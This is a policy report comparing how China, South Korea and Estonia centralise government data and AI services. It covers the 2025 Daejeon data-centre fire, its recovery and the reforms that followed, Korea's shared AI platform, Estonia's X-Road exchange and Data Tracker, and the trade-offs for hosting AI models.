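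### How centralised the system is

Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, argue that companies and local governments have more freedom to act than they would under the chain of command from Beijing that Western accounts often describe. They looked at the state as an investor in, regulator of and customer of private AI firms.

As an investor, the state usually holds a minority stake. It influences strategy through board seats and special shares but leaves daily business to managers. As a regulator, the central government sets goals that local officials pursue in their own ways, often with subsidies and sometimes by not enforcing rules. For example, Wuhan licensed Baidu's driverless taxis in 2022, before China had a national law on who is liable when one crashes.

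Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped draft the safety standard, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Baidu and other companies also lobbied against the first draft of the Interim Measures in 2023, while scholars criticised it in public. That draft required all training data and answers to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee, and the final version was softer. This supports Cheng and Lim's argument, but the companies won concessions on technical feasibility, and there is no sign that they could have bargained over the political content.

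Cheng and Lim's most original evidence concerns government data. Other researchers have found that firms with public security contracts become more innovative, and think access to surveillance data is the reason. Cheng and Lim read some of the contracts. The facial recognition company Yitu had to hand over its custom-made software to a railway police bureau, return all data and delete its own copies. Huawei, which runs the Sichuan provincial government's cloud, must return and destroy all data at the end of the project or pay a penalty of 30% of the contract's value. Cheng and Lim think the firms innovate instead because they have to adapt their products to what officials ask for.

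A contract shows what a company promised, but the company could break that promise without outsiders finding out. Cheng and Lim acknowledge this kind of limit and don't rule out informal deals that give some firms more data. They examined only a few contracts, though the Sichuan one is especially relevant because it covers the sort of provincial cloud that the guidelines call for AI platforms to build on.

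The contracts protect the government's data from companies, but even if every company complies, they don't protect citizens from the government, which keeps all the data. A company that can't use police footage has less power than is usually assumed, and the police have more exclusive control of that footage. Cheng and Lim's argument therefore usefully corrects the idea that Chinese AI firms simply benefit from state data, but it does little to ease concerns about surveillance.

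Their paper came out in September 2025, a month before the guidelines, which reduced local discretion over government models. Counties lose most of their discretion. Provinces still choose their own suppliers, but for common tasks they are expected to choose from models filed with the Cyberspace Administration, and many may choose the same one. Colville and colleagues describe DeepSeek as the government's de facto model for public services. If they are right, a flaw in DeepSeek's model could affect many provinces at once, even though each runs its own platform.

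## South Korea's data-centre fire and its shared government AI service

Many South Korean government bodies relied on the same data centre. A fire there on 26 September 2025 stopped 709 government systems.

The building, in Daejeon, houses the main data centre of the National Information Resources Service (NIRS), which runs computers for other government bodies. It held about 40% of the roughly 1,600 systems at the agency's three main sites, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. Two months after the fire, the government began trials of an AI service for all ministries at another NIRS centre, in Daegu.

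### How a fire in one room stopped 709 systems

The fire began during work to make the building safer. NIRS originally kept its backup batteries in the basement, but put batteries in the server rooms after it built a government cloud in 2012. A 2022 fire at a private data centre run by SK C&C alerted NIRS to the danger of lithium batteries, and in 2024 NIRS started a project to move its batteries back to the basement. This history comes from *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by the National AI Strategy Committee, which the president had told to redesign the government's computer systems.

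At about 8.15 p.m. on the 26th, a battery sparked while workers were moving the batteries out of a fifth-floor server room. The fire gutted the room, destroyed 96 systems and burned for almost 22 hours. Early on the 27th, NIRS shut down the other 613 of the building's 709 systems. It could not start switching them back on until the evening of the 28th, after engineers had repaired the cooling and restarted the network and security equipment.

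The outage hit the main public services portal, the systems of local community centres and the national system for reporting infectious diseases. The government first expected to need up to a month to recover the 96 destroyed systems, as Lee (2025) reported in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*. Full recovery took 95 days.

| Date in 2025 | Systems working again, out of 709 |
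|---|---|
| 11 October | 238 |
| 23 October | about 450 |
| 14 November | 693 |
| 30 December | 709 |

The two October figures come from Asia Business Daily's *238 Systems Restored After NIRA Fire... Recovery Rate at 33.6%* and w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025), and the later ones come from the committee. Engineers rebuilt the last 16 systems in Daegu rather than returning them to Daejeon.

### Which systems had copies elsewhere

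A backup is a stored copy of data, while disaster recovery prepares a way to resume the service elsewhere, ideally on a second set of machines that can take over. Many systems in Daejeon had backups but no second set of machines. According to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, only 4.3% of systems there had server-based disaster recovery, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did. The newspaper also reported that only 352 systems had remote backups, mainly at a centre in Gongju. An interior ministry source told reporters that 95 of the 96 destroyed systems had some form of backup. Engineers still had to obtain new equipment and restore the data by hand.

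The exception was G-Drive, where civil servants kept their work documents. The fire destroyed 858 terabytes of files, and the government judged them hard to recover because there was no backup, according to Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*. Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* gives the number of users as 125,000, an average of about 7 gigabytes each.

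The ministry source said G-Drive was too large to back up. This is a weak excuse, since its 858 terabytes would fit on 43 20-terabyte hard disks. A proper backup service costs much more than the disks, but the state had already paid to store the files once.

Some agencies had seen the danger. In March 2024, one asked NIRS to set up disaster recovery for a system in the top importance grade. NIRS replied in April that it could not do so until the government settled its policy for that grade. The government still had not done so when the fire broke out 17 months later. An agency with its own computers could have paid for a second site, so in this case using the shared centre made the agency less safe.

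### What the auditors found

The Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, published its findings on 7 September 2026. NIRS had hired two companies to move the batteries for 3.04 billion won (about $2.3 million). One passed its whole share to the other, which had already handed its share to a third company. The third company then gave much of the job to two firms with no registration for electrical work. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that the workers dismantled the battery racks without fully cutting the power or properly insulating the cable ends. The auditors presume that sparks between two racks started the fire.

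NIRS had several chances to notice the subcontracting. An employee of one contractor missed all ten progress meetings, and a site manager reported in August that outside workers were coming, but NIRS did not check who they were. Five months before the fire, the National Fire Agency asked to inspect the building, but an official refused because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). During the fire, NIRS staff asked firefighters not to use water, to protect the equipment.

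The auditors also blamed NIRS for part of the delay. Its emergency manual set no target times for recovery, so staff started with the worst-damaged rooms rather than the most important services. Twelve of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to return. NIRS had estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won, but a study for the auditors put the total, including social costs, at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million).

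These findings explain why the building caught fire, but better contractors would not have helped the systems that had no second site, a problem the committee addressed.

### The reforms

The government plans to close the Daejeon centre by 2030. Since February 2026, stricter rules have required fire-resistant walls between batteries and computers in public data centres. Parliament had tightened the law for private data centres after the 2022 fire, but in June 2025 nearly 70% of the facilities running the most important public systems still had no separate battery room.

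Agencies with disaster recovery must also hold a realistic drill at least once a year. The committee modelled this on the state nuclear power company, which cuts power to its own headquarters without warning to test whether its second site takes over.

The committee proposed four grades of system and set recovery times for the top three.

| Grade | Example | Back in service within | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
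| A1 | Resident registration | 1 hour | Two sites running at the same time |
| A2 | Epidemic control data | 3 to 12 hours | A second site on standby |
| A3 | Official documents, budget accounts | 1 to 5 days | Copied data, loaded onto other machines |
| A4 | Agency websites, staff messengers | No target | Backup stored at another location |

The government doesn't run every system at two sites because of the cost. In 2026 it budgeted 212 billion won to run 13 systems live at two sites, about 16 billion won each, and 94 billion won to copy the data of 121 systems, less than 0.8 billion won each. The committee plans to have the remaining A1 systems ready by 2028 and the lowest two grades by 2030, so some essential services will depend on a single site for another year or more.

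The other main reform is to keep only classified data in government centres and move the rest to private clouds. The committee argues that companies have better engineers, and that NIRS, with about 300 officials and 1,000 contract workers, can't match their pay. But the task force behind the plan included executives from Samsung SDS, Naver Cloud and other companies that could win the business. The 2022 fire was in a private data centre, so moving a system to a company protects it from a fire only if the contract covers a second site.

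### One AI service for every ministry

The AI service has two parts. The shared AI platform gives central and local governments models, data and computing power for building their own tools. OnAI is an office suite with email, messaging, a file drive, video meetings and an AI assistant.

The science and interior ministries announced the platform on 24 November 2025 and planned a full launch in early 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea initiative to let public-sector workers use outside AI tools* (2025). The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body, manages the project with the interior ministry. In 2026 the interior ministry reported that the platform was operating (Ministry of the Interior and Safety, 2026).

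Samsung SDS and Naver Cloud supply the software, and officials can use about 30 models (Han, 2026, *범정부 AI 공통기반, 챗봇 넘어 에이전트로…최신 민간 모델 품는다*). In early 2025, National Intelligence Service guidelines limited ministries to South Korean models, an NIA official told Thian (*South Korea's quest to move from Digital Platform Government to AI Government*). By April 2026, Naver Cloud was offering foreign models too (DigitalToday). Either the rule had changed or it allowed foreign models hosted by a Korean company. The guidelines gave an intelligence agency a say in which models civil servants could use, something USAi's published rules do not do.

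Four agencies had OnAI's mobile version in April 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Even Document Transfers Were Difficult... Rigid Government Administration Transformed by AI*. Nine agencies had adopted the suite by July, according to Kang's (2026) *공공 업무플랫폼 '온AI' 확산 속도…삼성SDS·네이버, 47개 기관 놓고 경쟁*. By October, 25 had adopted it, and the government wants all 47 central agencies on it by the end of the year, according to Seoul Shinmun's *보고서에 회의록 정리까지”…‘AI 동료’에 공직사회 확 달라졌다* (2026). On phones, officials log in with a government employee ID, and the app blocks screenshots and limits saved files.

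The government is due to launch a separate service for the public on 15 December, with a chatbot for tax and other official business, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026).

### What is tested and logged

NIA has built 30,000 test items for the platform and planned to add 20,000 for AI agents in 2026. Han's report gives no scores or pass marks, so it isn't clear whether a model can fail the tests. The interior ministry has also drafted ethical standards for public-sector AI and sent agencies a guide.

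The platform's legal assistant shows why testing should continue once a tool is in use. Civil servants built it in about a month, and every official has been able to try it since July 2026, according to Shin & Kim's *공무원이 직접 만든 ‘AI 법령 비서’ 시범 개시* (2026). It searches about 60,000 Supreme Court rulings and 240,000 items of national law and regulation, but its local rules initially covered only five cities and provinces. An official in Busan, which is not among the five, could get a confident answer that leaves out a local ordinance. The government treats the answers as material for review, not as legal decisions, but the official still has to know what is missing.

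The platform doesn't yet have a single gateway for all its models. In August 2026, NIA put a second phase out to tender that includes one, along with a link between the government's internal network and the internet. The contract runs for 180 days, so the gateway should arrive in early 2027 at the earliest. The contract also covers analysing logs from both networks to detect attacks. Han's account mentions no limit on how long NIA may keep the logs or who may read them. NIA should set those limits before the gateway opens.

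### Whether the AI service has a second site

The shared platform's chips are in Daegu, according to slides by Lim (2025) of NIA. The government provides the building, and private companies run their clouds inside it. Samsung SDS's *Empowering the Future of Public Service* shows that NIRS operates the security equipment that protects Samsung SDS's cloud. The National Intelligence Service gave that cloud its highest security grade in 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Selected as the Official Collaboration Tool for "OnAI"*.

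Neither Lim's slides nor Han's description of the second phase mentions a site that could take over from Daegu. Having two suppliers gives some protection, since a bad update from Samsung SDS would leave Naver Cloud's software running, but it would give none against a fire if both depend on the same building. The 16 systems that moved from Daejeon have also made Daegu more important.

On the committee's scale, a chatbot would probably fall in the lowest grade, with the staff messengers. That grade seems right as long as the service only drafts and summarises, because officials can do that work themselves for a few days, but it would be wrong once agencies rely on AI agents to process applications. OnAI already needs more protection because it holds email and files. As with G-Drive, it matters where the drive's second copy is kept, and the ministry should publish the location.

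### The outage arithmetic

The figures in this part are illustrative. Suppose that 40 agencies each run their own system and that each system works 99% of the time. Each agency is then without its system for 87.6 of the year's 8,760 hours, a total of 3,504 hours across all 40. If the agencies instead share one system that works 99.9% of the time, the total falls by 90%, to about 350 hours.

But with the shared system, all 40 agencies are down together for almost nine hours a year. With separate systems that fail independently, four or more agencies would be down at the same time for about six hours a year, and all 40 practically never.

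Simultaneous outages matter because agencies cover for one another. A resident who can't get a certificate online can usually go to a local office, unless its system is down too. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of agencies down at once, so that two together do four times as much harm as one. Under that assumption, the shared system does almost three times as much harm as the separate ones, although it loses a tenth of the hours.

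| Arrangement | Agency-hours lost per year | Time with all 40 down | Harm on the squared scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 separate systems, 99% | 3,504 | practically none | 4,871 |
| One shared system, 99.9% | 350 | 8.8 hours | 14,016 |
| Shared, two fully independent sites | 0.35 | 32 seconds | 14 |
| Shared, two sites, one failure in ten hits both | 35 | 53 minutes | 1,413 |

A second site that can take over instantly changes the result. If each site is down 0.1% of the time and the failures are independent, both are down together for one millionth of the time (0.001 × 0.001). Real sites share software, administrators and passwords, so the last row assumes that one failure in ten hits both. Let u be the share of time that one site is down and c the share of failures that both suffer. The service is then down for roughly

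cu + ((1 − c)u)²

of the time. With u = 0.001 and c = 0.1, the first term is about 120 times the second. A government that already has two sites therefore gains more from making them differ than from adding a third.

The 99.9% figure covers only ordinary faults. If a fire also shut the single site for 30 days once every 50 years, agencies would lose 28,800 agency-hours each time, or an average of 576 a year, which is more than they lose to all ordinary faults together. Sharing would still lose fewer hours than separate systems unless such a fire happened more often than about once in nine years. If a standby site took over within 12 hours, the loss from the fire would fall to 480 agency-hours. South Korea's A2 grade therefore protects against a fire like the one in Daejeon, but not against an ordinary nine-hour fault, which would end before the standby took over.

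Estonia avoids the problem by leaving records with the agencies that collect them. Each extra copy is also another database that an insider could sell, as seems to have happened in the Kazakh leaks.

### Indonesia's ransomware attack

A second site can also copy damaged files from the first. On 20 June 2024 attackers encrypted files at Indonesia's temporary national data centre in Surabaya and demanded $8 million for the key. The attack disrupted more than 200 national and local government bodies and severely slowed immigration checks at airports. The government refused to pay. Officials admitted that about 98% of the data at the centre had no backup, partly because backups were optional for agencies. In early July the attackers released the key for free and apologised.

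Two live sites would not have been enough in Surabaya, because a site that instantly copies every change at the other also copies an attacker's encryption. An attacker with an administrator's password may also be able to reach both. The remedy is an older copy that the live system can't overwrite. South Korea's task force proposed keeping such copies at Gongju, protected against electromagnetic, chemical and biological attack. Storing old copies is much cheaper than running two sites, so there is little excuse for making them optional.

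### A security model for the public sector

South Korea also wants to use AI to help stop attacks like this one. In July 2026 Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, announced a model that would find weaknesses in software. Developers would further train existing Korean models on security data and deploy the result in the public sector before the end of the year. Lee (2026), in *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*, reports that Bae expects governments to tighten control over the best models, which he called "almost like nuclear weapons". The US government had made Anthropic withdraw two models a month earlier, so he had reason to worry about depending on foreign models.

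In September the ministry chose a group led by Naver Cloud for a project that seems to carry out this plan. The group has 32 members, including a nuclear power company and the Financial Security Institute, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026). It will train the model on security operations data using 256 GPUs, according to Financial News' *NAVER Cloud to Develop Government’s ‘Cybersecurity-Specialized AI’... Supported with 256 GPUs* (2026). Bae estimated that a model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, so the Korean model will probably find fewer weaknesses than the best foreign ones.

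The group plans two very large models, trials at important national facilities, and an open release (Financial News' *NAVER Cloud Begins Developing Two 700B-Class Cybersecurity-Specialized AI Models* (2026)). An open release would let a small hospital scan its own software without sending the code to anyone. It would also let attackers scan the same software without going through NIA's gateway. The government could reduce this risk by giving public bodies the model some months before the release so they can fix the flaws it finds. That would help only if they made the repairs in time, and NIRS had known about the problem with its batteries for almost three years before the fire.

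## Estonia's data exchange without a central store

Estonia has linked its government databases without gathering the records in one place. Since 2001, its agencies have used X-Road, open-source software that lets one agency's system query another's over the internet. The population register, the health insurance fund and the police each keep their own records and decide which queries to answer. Kazakhstan's Smart Data Ukimet, by contrast, collects data from many agencies into a single store.

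Estonia built its state AI assistant to use X-Road, which lets a whole government share data without giving one operator a view of everything. X-Road itself hosts no AI models and carries no prompts.

### One query, from office to register

To confirm an applicant's address, an official in a town's benefits office would log in to the office's own software, because X-Road identifies organisations and each organisation identifies its own staff. The software would then send the query to the office's security server, which handles all the office's traffic with other X-Road members.

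According to the *X-Road Security Architecture* (2019), the system's technical specification, an office's security server signs each request with the office's private key and sends it over an encrypted connection directly to the population register's security server. That server checks the office's certificate, and then whether the register has granted the office access to the requested service. The software refuses every request that the owner of the data has not allowed, so joining X-Road does not by itself give an office access to any database. The register's server signs the reply with the register's key and sends it back.

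Both servers log the exchange. By default, each server has its new entries time-stamped once a minute, according to *How Is the Time-Stamping Service Used in X-Road* from NIIS, the Nordic institute that maintains the software. An authority that both sides trust issues the time-stamp, which fixes the entries' hashes at that moment. Changing one letter of an entry would change its hash, so neither side could rewrite its log without an auditor noticing. Each side also holds the other's signature on the data it received, and NIIS's *Message Logging in X-Road 7* describes the logs as usable evidence in court.

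The record is hard to alter, but it can easily be lost. By default, the server deletes archived entries after 30 days, and each organisation must move them to long-term storage itself. According to *answer to request*, an official reply to an enquiry, Estonia sets no general retention period for logs, and the period depends on the law or statute that governs each system. An administrator can also log only the headers (who asked whom, and when) without the content. NIIS's *X-Road Logs Explained* warns that such a log loses all its value as evidence, because nobody can check a signature without the message.

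Leaving message content out of the logs protects privacy, because a full log of a health database's answers is itself a collection of health data. X-Road stores that log unencrypted unless the administrator turns encryption on. The signature proves only that the benefits office sent the query. To identify the official responsible, an investigator needs the office's login records or a query that included the official's identity, which X-Road allows but does not require.

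### What stays central

The state's Information System Authority (RIA) operates X-Road in Estonia. It runs a central server that holds the list of members and their security servers, the list of authorities trusted to issue certificates and time-stamps, and a few security settings. The central server signs this information, and every security server downloads a copy.

The operator can therefore cut off any member without disturbing the others, much as GSA can remove a supplier from USAi. But it can't read the queries, because they never pass through its machines. An Estonian witness told Canadian MPs that the state sets and supervises the terms on which members exchange data but does not look at what they send, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

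If the central server fails, the security servers keep working for a while with the copy they have. If time-stamping fails, the security servers process messages for another four hours by default. A fire in one agency's server room would take down that agency's databases and leave the rest running, so Estonia is less vulnerable to a disaster like the one in Daejeon.

Services often depend on several databases at once. If a benefit application needs answers from five registers, each of which works 99.9% of the time and fails independently, all five are available only 99.5% of the time. The application is unavailable for about 44 hours a year, compared with under nine for a single register. The population register is also a single point of failure for every service that can't proceed without an address. X-Road lets the register's owner run several security servers in parallel, but the database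 behind them needs its own second site.

### The Data Tracker

Access logs are of little use to the people whose records were viewed if only officials can read them. Since 2017, Estonians have been able to log in to the state portal, eesti.ee, and use the Data Tracker to see which bodies looked at their data, when and why.

The tracker follows the same distributed design as X-Road. The Information System Authority (RIA) supplies a protocol, and each database's owner must build its own service to respond to it, according to RIA's *Data tracker*. When someone opens the tracker, the portal queries each connected database for entries about that person and shows the results together. This removes the need for a central archive of everybody's lookups, which would reveal who had been under investigation or in debt.

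Liisa Pakosta, the justice and digital affairs minister, said in Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) that the data tracker has helped to uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. But joining is voluntary, and *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks* (Tähismaa, 2026) reports that after nine years only 22 of more than 300 state databases had joined. An empty page in the tracker may therefore mean either that nobody looked at a person's data or that the body that looked has not joined.

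On 26 November 2026 the government approved a bill to make joining compulsory. The July draft, *Avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise ja sellega seonduvalt teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (2026), set a date of 1 January 2028 for databases connected to X-Road. It exempted databases that don't contain Estonian personal identification codes and those set up under international treaties. Owners of exempt databases would have to give RIA their reasons. People could see entries for three years, or for less if a database's rules set a shorter period. Because the bill also amends court procedure, it needs a majority of all members of parliament, not just of those voting.

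### What the tracker would still miss

The draft covers queries that one database sends to another, so it would not cover an officer opening a file in their own agency's database. The Finance Ministry's IT centre (RmIT) raised this while the bill was being prepared, arguing in *Arvamuse avaldamine avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamis-kavatsusele* (2025) that real transparency would also have to cover what officials do. Browsing by staff is a common form of misuse, and agencies with large databases of their own, such as the police, would have the most opportunity for it.

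The bill also changes who reports a lookup. At the health insurance fund, the body that holds the data currently makes the report, according to Tervisekassa's *Tähelepanekud eelnõu osas* (2026). The bill gives this duty to the body that asked. Only that body knows the purpose of the query, as Sepp, Aas, Jakobson and colleagues (2026) point out in the bill's explanatory memorandum, *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*, and an entry without a purpose is not much use.

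But the draft makes the body that may have misused the data responsible for disclosing the query. If a clerk in the benefits office looked up a neighbour, the benefits office would report the lookup, and a fault in its software would leave the neighbour's page empty. The population register would still have the signed query in its log, unless it had already deleted it. The draft allows but doesn't require the body that supplied the data to report as well. RIA could make up for this by regularly comparing a sample of the two sets of records.

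Police and security lookups are the hardest case, because a suspect who saw an entry during an investigation could destroy evidence. The draft therefore withholds such entries until the legal restriction ends, and Pakosta has said that people would be notified after the proceedings. Under the memorandum, the body that restricts the person's right to know decides whether to hide an entry, not RIA. RIA would check whether a database had joined, but not whether an investigation that had ended still justified a hidden entry. Systems that hold state secrets don't have to join X-Road, so the duty would not apply to them.

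### When the ministry cut off the police

One part of the government has already made the tracker a condition of access. The enforcement register, which is used for debt collection, also lets authorised bodies request account data from banks automatically. Investigative agencies could use it only if account holders could see the queries from 1 October 2026. The tax authority and the bailiffs connected in time, but the police and the Internal Security Service did not finish the necessary software. On 22 October the ministry asked the centre that runs the register to close their access immediately, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026).

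Margo Palloson, head of the Internal Security Service, asked for the access back. He argued that the law doesn't require security authorities to use the tracker for security duties or for vetting people who need clearance, according to Daily Baltic's *Kapo seeks restored access to enforcement register* (2026). He said his agency had not queried the register for criminal cases since 1 October and had disabled that function.

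In Estonia, the power to withdraw access, which GSA used against a company, was used on behalf of people whose bank accounts the police could search. It worked because the condition had a deadline and a simple test, and because the ministry that enforced it was not the one in charge of the police. Palloson's objection concerns the queries that outsiders are least able to observe. If he is right about the law, parliament would have to change it before the ministry could require the tracker for those queries.

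### A photo theft, police cameras and a data warehouse

Some of Estonia's worst data problems arose at points X-Road does not control. In July 2021 police arrested a man in Tallinn on suspicion of downloading 286,438 identity photographs from a state database, about one for every five residents. The thief already had people's names and identification codes. A service that RIA managed failed to check properly who was asking, so he could request the photographs one at a time.

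Even without a store that joined many agencies' records, a single register with a picture of nearly everyone was valuable enough to steal from, and one faulty service gave the thief a way in. Signatures and encryption protect a query in transit, but they don't help if the service at the other end answers a query it should have refused. An hourly cap on the number of people whose photographs the service released would probably have exposed the thief much sooner. RIA is also responsible for the security of X-Road, so Estonia can't assume that a competent central operator will build every service well.

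In spring 2025 journalists reported that the police had for years used cameras to read and store the number plates of passing cars. Critics objected that the law did not clearly authorize this. They included the Chancellor of Justice, Ülle Madise, who reviews whether laws and officials respect the constitution. The police suspended the system while the government worked on a legal basis. X-Road's rules apply when one body asks another for data. The police gathered the plate records themselves and searched them in their own system, so no other agency could refuse them access, and a tracker limited to exchanges would not have shown drivers that their records had been collected or searched.

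The same year, parliament passed a bill that would have let the Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU), which investigates money laundering, copy data from state registers into its own data warehouse and search it with automated tools. President Alar Karis refused to sign the bill, objecting that it intruded into the lives of people who were not suspected of anything.

Copying data into a warehouse removes most of the protection that a distributed design gives. When the Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU) queries the population register about one person, the register can check the FIU's authority and keep a signed record of the query. Once the FIU has its own copy, the register records one bulk transfer and has no record of the thousands of searches that follow. The FIU would decide which searches to allow and keep the only log of them.

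The FIU still had a serious argument for joining the data. X-Road works well when an official already has a name, but money launderers spread payments over companies and relatives so that no single record looks suspicious. An investigator may need the joined data to learn which name to ask about. As a compromise, the FIU could search records under pseudonyms that another body controls. To see a name, it would have to justify the request to that body, which would log it. Kazakhstan's hashing could work this way if someone outside the analysing agency held the key.

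An agency can also have much of the power of a data warehouse without building one. The banks kept the statements, but the FIU could request data from many banks through a single channel, the enforcement register. Pakosta suspended this access in summer 2025 after an inspection found that the unit had obtained people's and companies' bank statements without an adequate legal basis, according to Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026). Madise had said that parliament should decide whether an agency may see bank statements.

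The suspension limited the FIU's ability to trace money. In Daily Baltic's *Money Laundering Data Bureau seeks powers back from parliament* (2026), which uses the outlet's own translation of the FIU's name, the unit's head, Matis Mäeker, said that if a fraudster sent €700,000 from a Finnish association to an Estonian account, the unit would have to tell Finland that it couldn't say where the money had gone. Parliament set out when the FIU may request bank data in October 2026, more than a year after the unit lost access. Finance minister Jürgen Ligi called the long interruption disproportionate. Parliament could have avoided much of the delay by writing the rules before the unit began using the channel.

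### Bürokratt, an assistant on top of the exchange

Bürokratt is the Estonian government's programme for an AI assistant that residents can use to deal with the whole state. Under the 2020 plan, each agency runs its own chatbot and the chatbots pass questions to one another. Someone who asks the chatbot on the police website about a parental benefit would get an answer from the agency that pays it. Once the user logs in, a chatbot can fetch their records from a register through X-Road, so the assistant doesn't need a copy of the register. The register's system still accepts or refuses each request and logs it.

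In its first years, Bürokratt was a chat window on several agencies' websites, where it mostly answered general questions and handed harder ones to an official. Completing a whole service across several agencies in one conversation remained an ambition. Kazakhstan's eGov GPT, which drafts applications for 50 services, went further in a few months by connecting everything to one central assistant. A network of chatbots takes longer because every agency has to train and maintain its own, and a small agency may have nobody to do it.

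Early versions of Bürokratt matched each question to a topic on a list that staff had prepared, then returned a prepared answer. Staff could measure how often the software chose the right topic. Such a chatbot can't invent a benefit that doesn't exist, but it fails on questions that nobody foresaw. A large language model handles those questions better but can make things up, so it needs hostile testing like GovTech's in Singapore. RIA publishes Bürokratt's code, which lets outsiders see how the software works but not how often an agency's chatbot gives wrong answers.

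Bürokratt also keeps conversations so that agency staff can review them and improve the answers. X-Road's protections don't cover these transcripts. A resident who tells a chatbot about a violent partner before asking how to change address has disclosed far more to the agency than the address query contains. The Data Tracker could show that the chatbot had looked up the address, but it would not show which officials later read the conversation, because it tracks queries between databases.

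### What a platform that hosts models could copy

A prompt can contain anything, so it can reveal far more than a query for an address, which has a fixed form. The model needs readable text to answer a prompt, so whoever runs the gateway and the model can read it during processing, even if the connection is encrypted. X-Road's main protection is that its operator never handles the content, which is impossible on a platform that sends every prompt through one central gateway.

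Estonia's way of keeping logs is easier to copy. Each agency could store its own prompts and answers and send the operator only time-stamped hashes. If an inspector later needed a conversation, the agency would hand over the text, and the hash would prove that nobody had edited it. The operator would hold no archive to search or lose. USAi separates agencies' records with access rules that GSA maintains. Under this arrangement, GSA would not have the text, though it would still have to make sure its own machines kept no temporary copies.

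An AI platform could also keep the rule that each owner approves access to its data. It could let a model request individual records through X-Road, under the identity of the official using the model, instead of loading whole databases into a shared library. The register's owner could then refuse a request, and the person concerned could see in the tracker that an official had used an AI tool on their file. This works for answering questions but not for training, which needs large amounts of data in one place. A trained model may also reproduce parts of the records it learned from, and no log can show whose data contributed to a particular answer.

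A government could give every agency its own gateway and its own copy of an open model. A central body would test models and publish a signed list of approved ones, which the gateways would download, as security servers download the list of members. The central body would then control which models were available without seeing any prompts, and a fire in one building would not stop every ministry's AI.

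The main obstacle is cost, since powerful models need expensive chips that would sit idle most of the day in a small agency. Most of the strongest commercial models are also available only through their developers or large cloud companies, so prompts would still leave the agency.

One safety weakness of keeping agencies' records separate is that nobody would see misuse spread over several agencies. Suppose each agency reviews an account after five flagged prompts, and an attacker with access to accounts in ten agencies sends four from each. No agency would review the account it hosts, but a central gateway that linked the accounts would detect 40 flagged prompts. Agencies could share hashed identifiers of flagged users to catch this, but that would create a small central list of suspects, which would need its own rules on access and deletion.

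Withdrawing a dangerous model would also take longer. A gateway that keeps working when the centre is unreachable will keep offering a model that the centre has just banned until it downloads the new list. A four-hour grace period, like the one X-Road allows when time-stamping fails, would do little harm if the model tended to misquote regulations, but would be far too long if it were leaking files. The operator could set a short period for models that can act on their own or open confidential records, and a long one for those that only draft text. The agencies with the most sensitive work would then lose their AI first when the centre failed.
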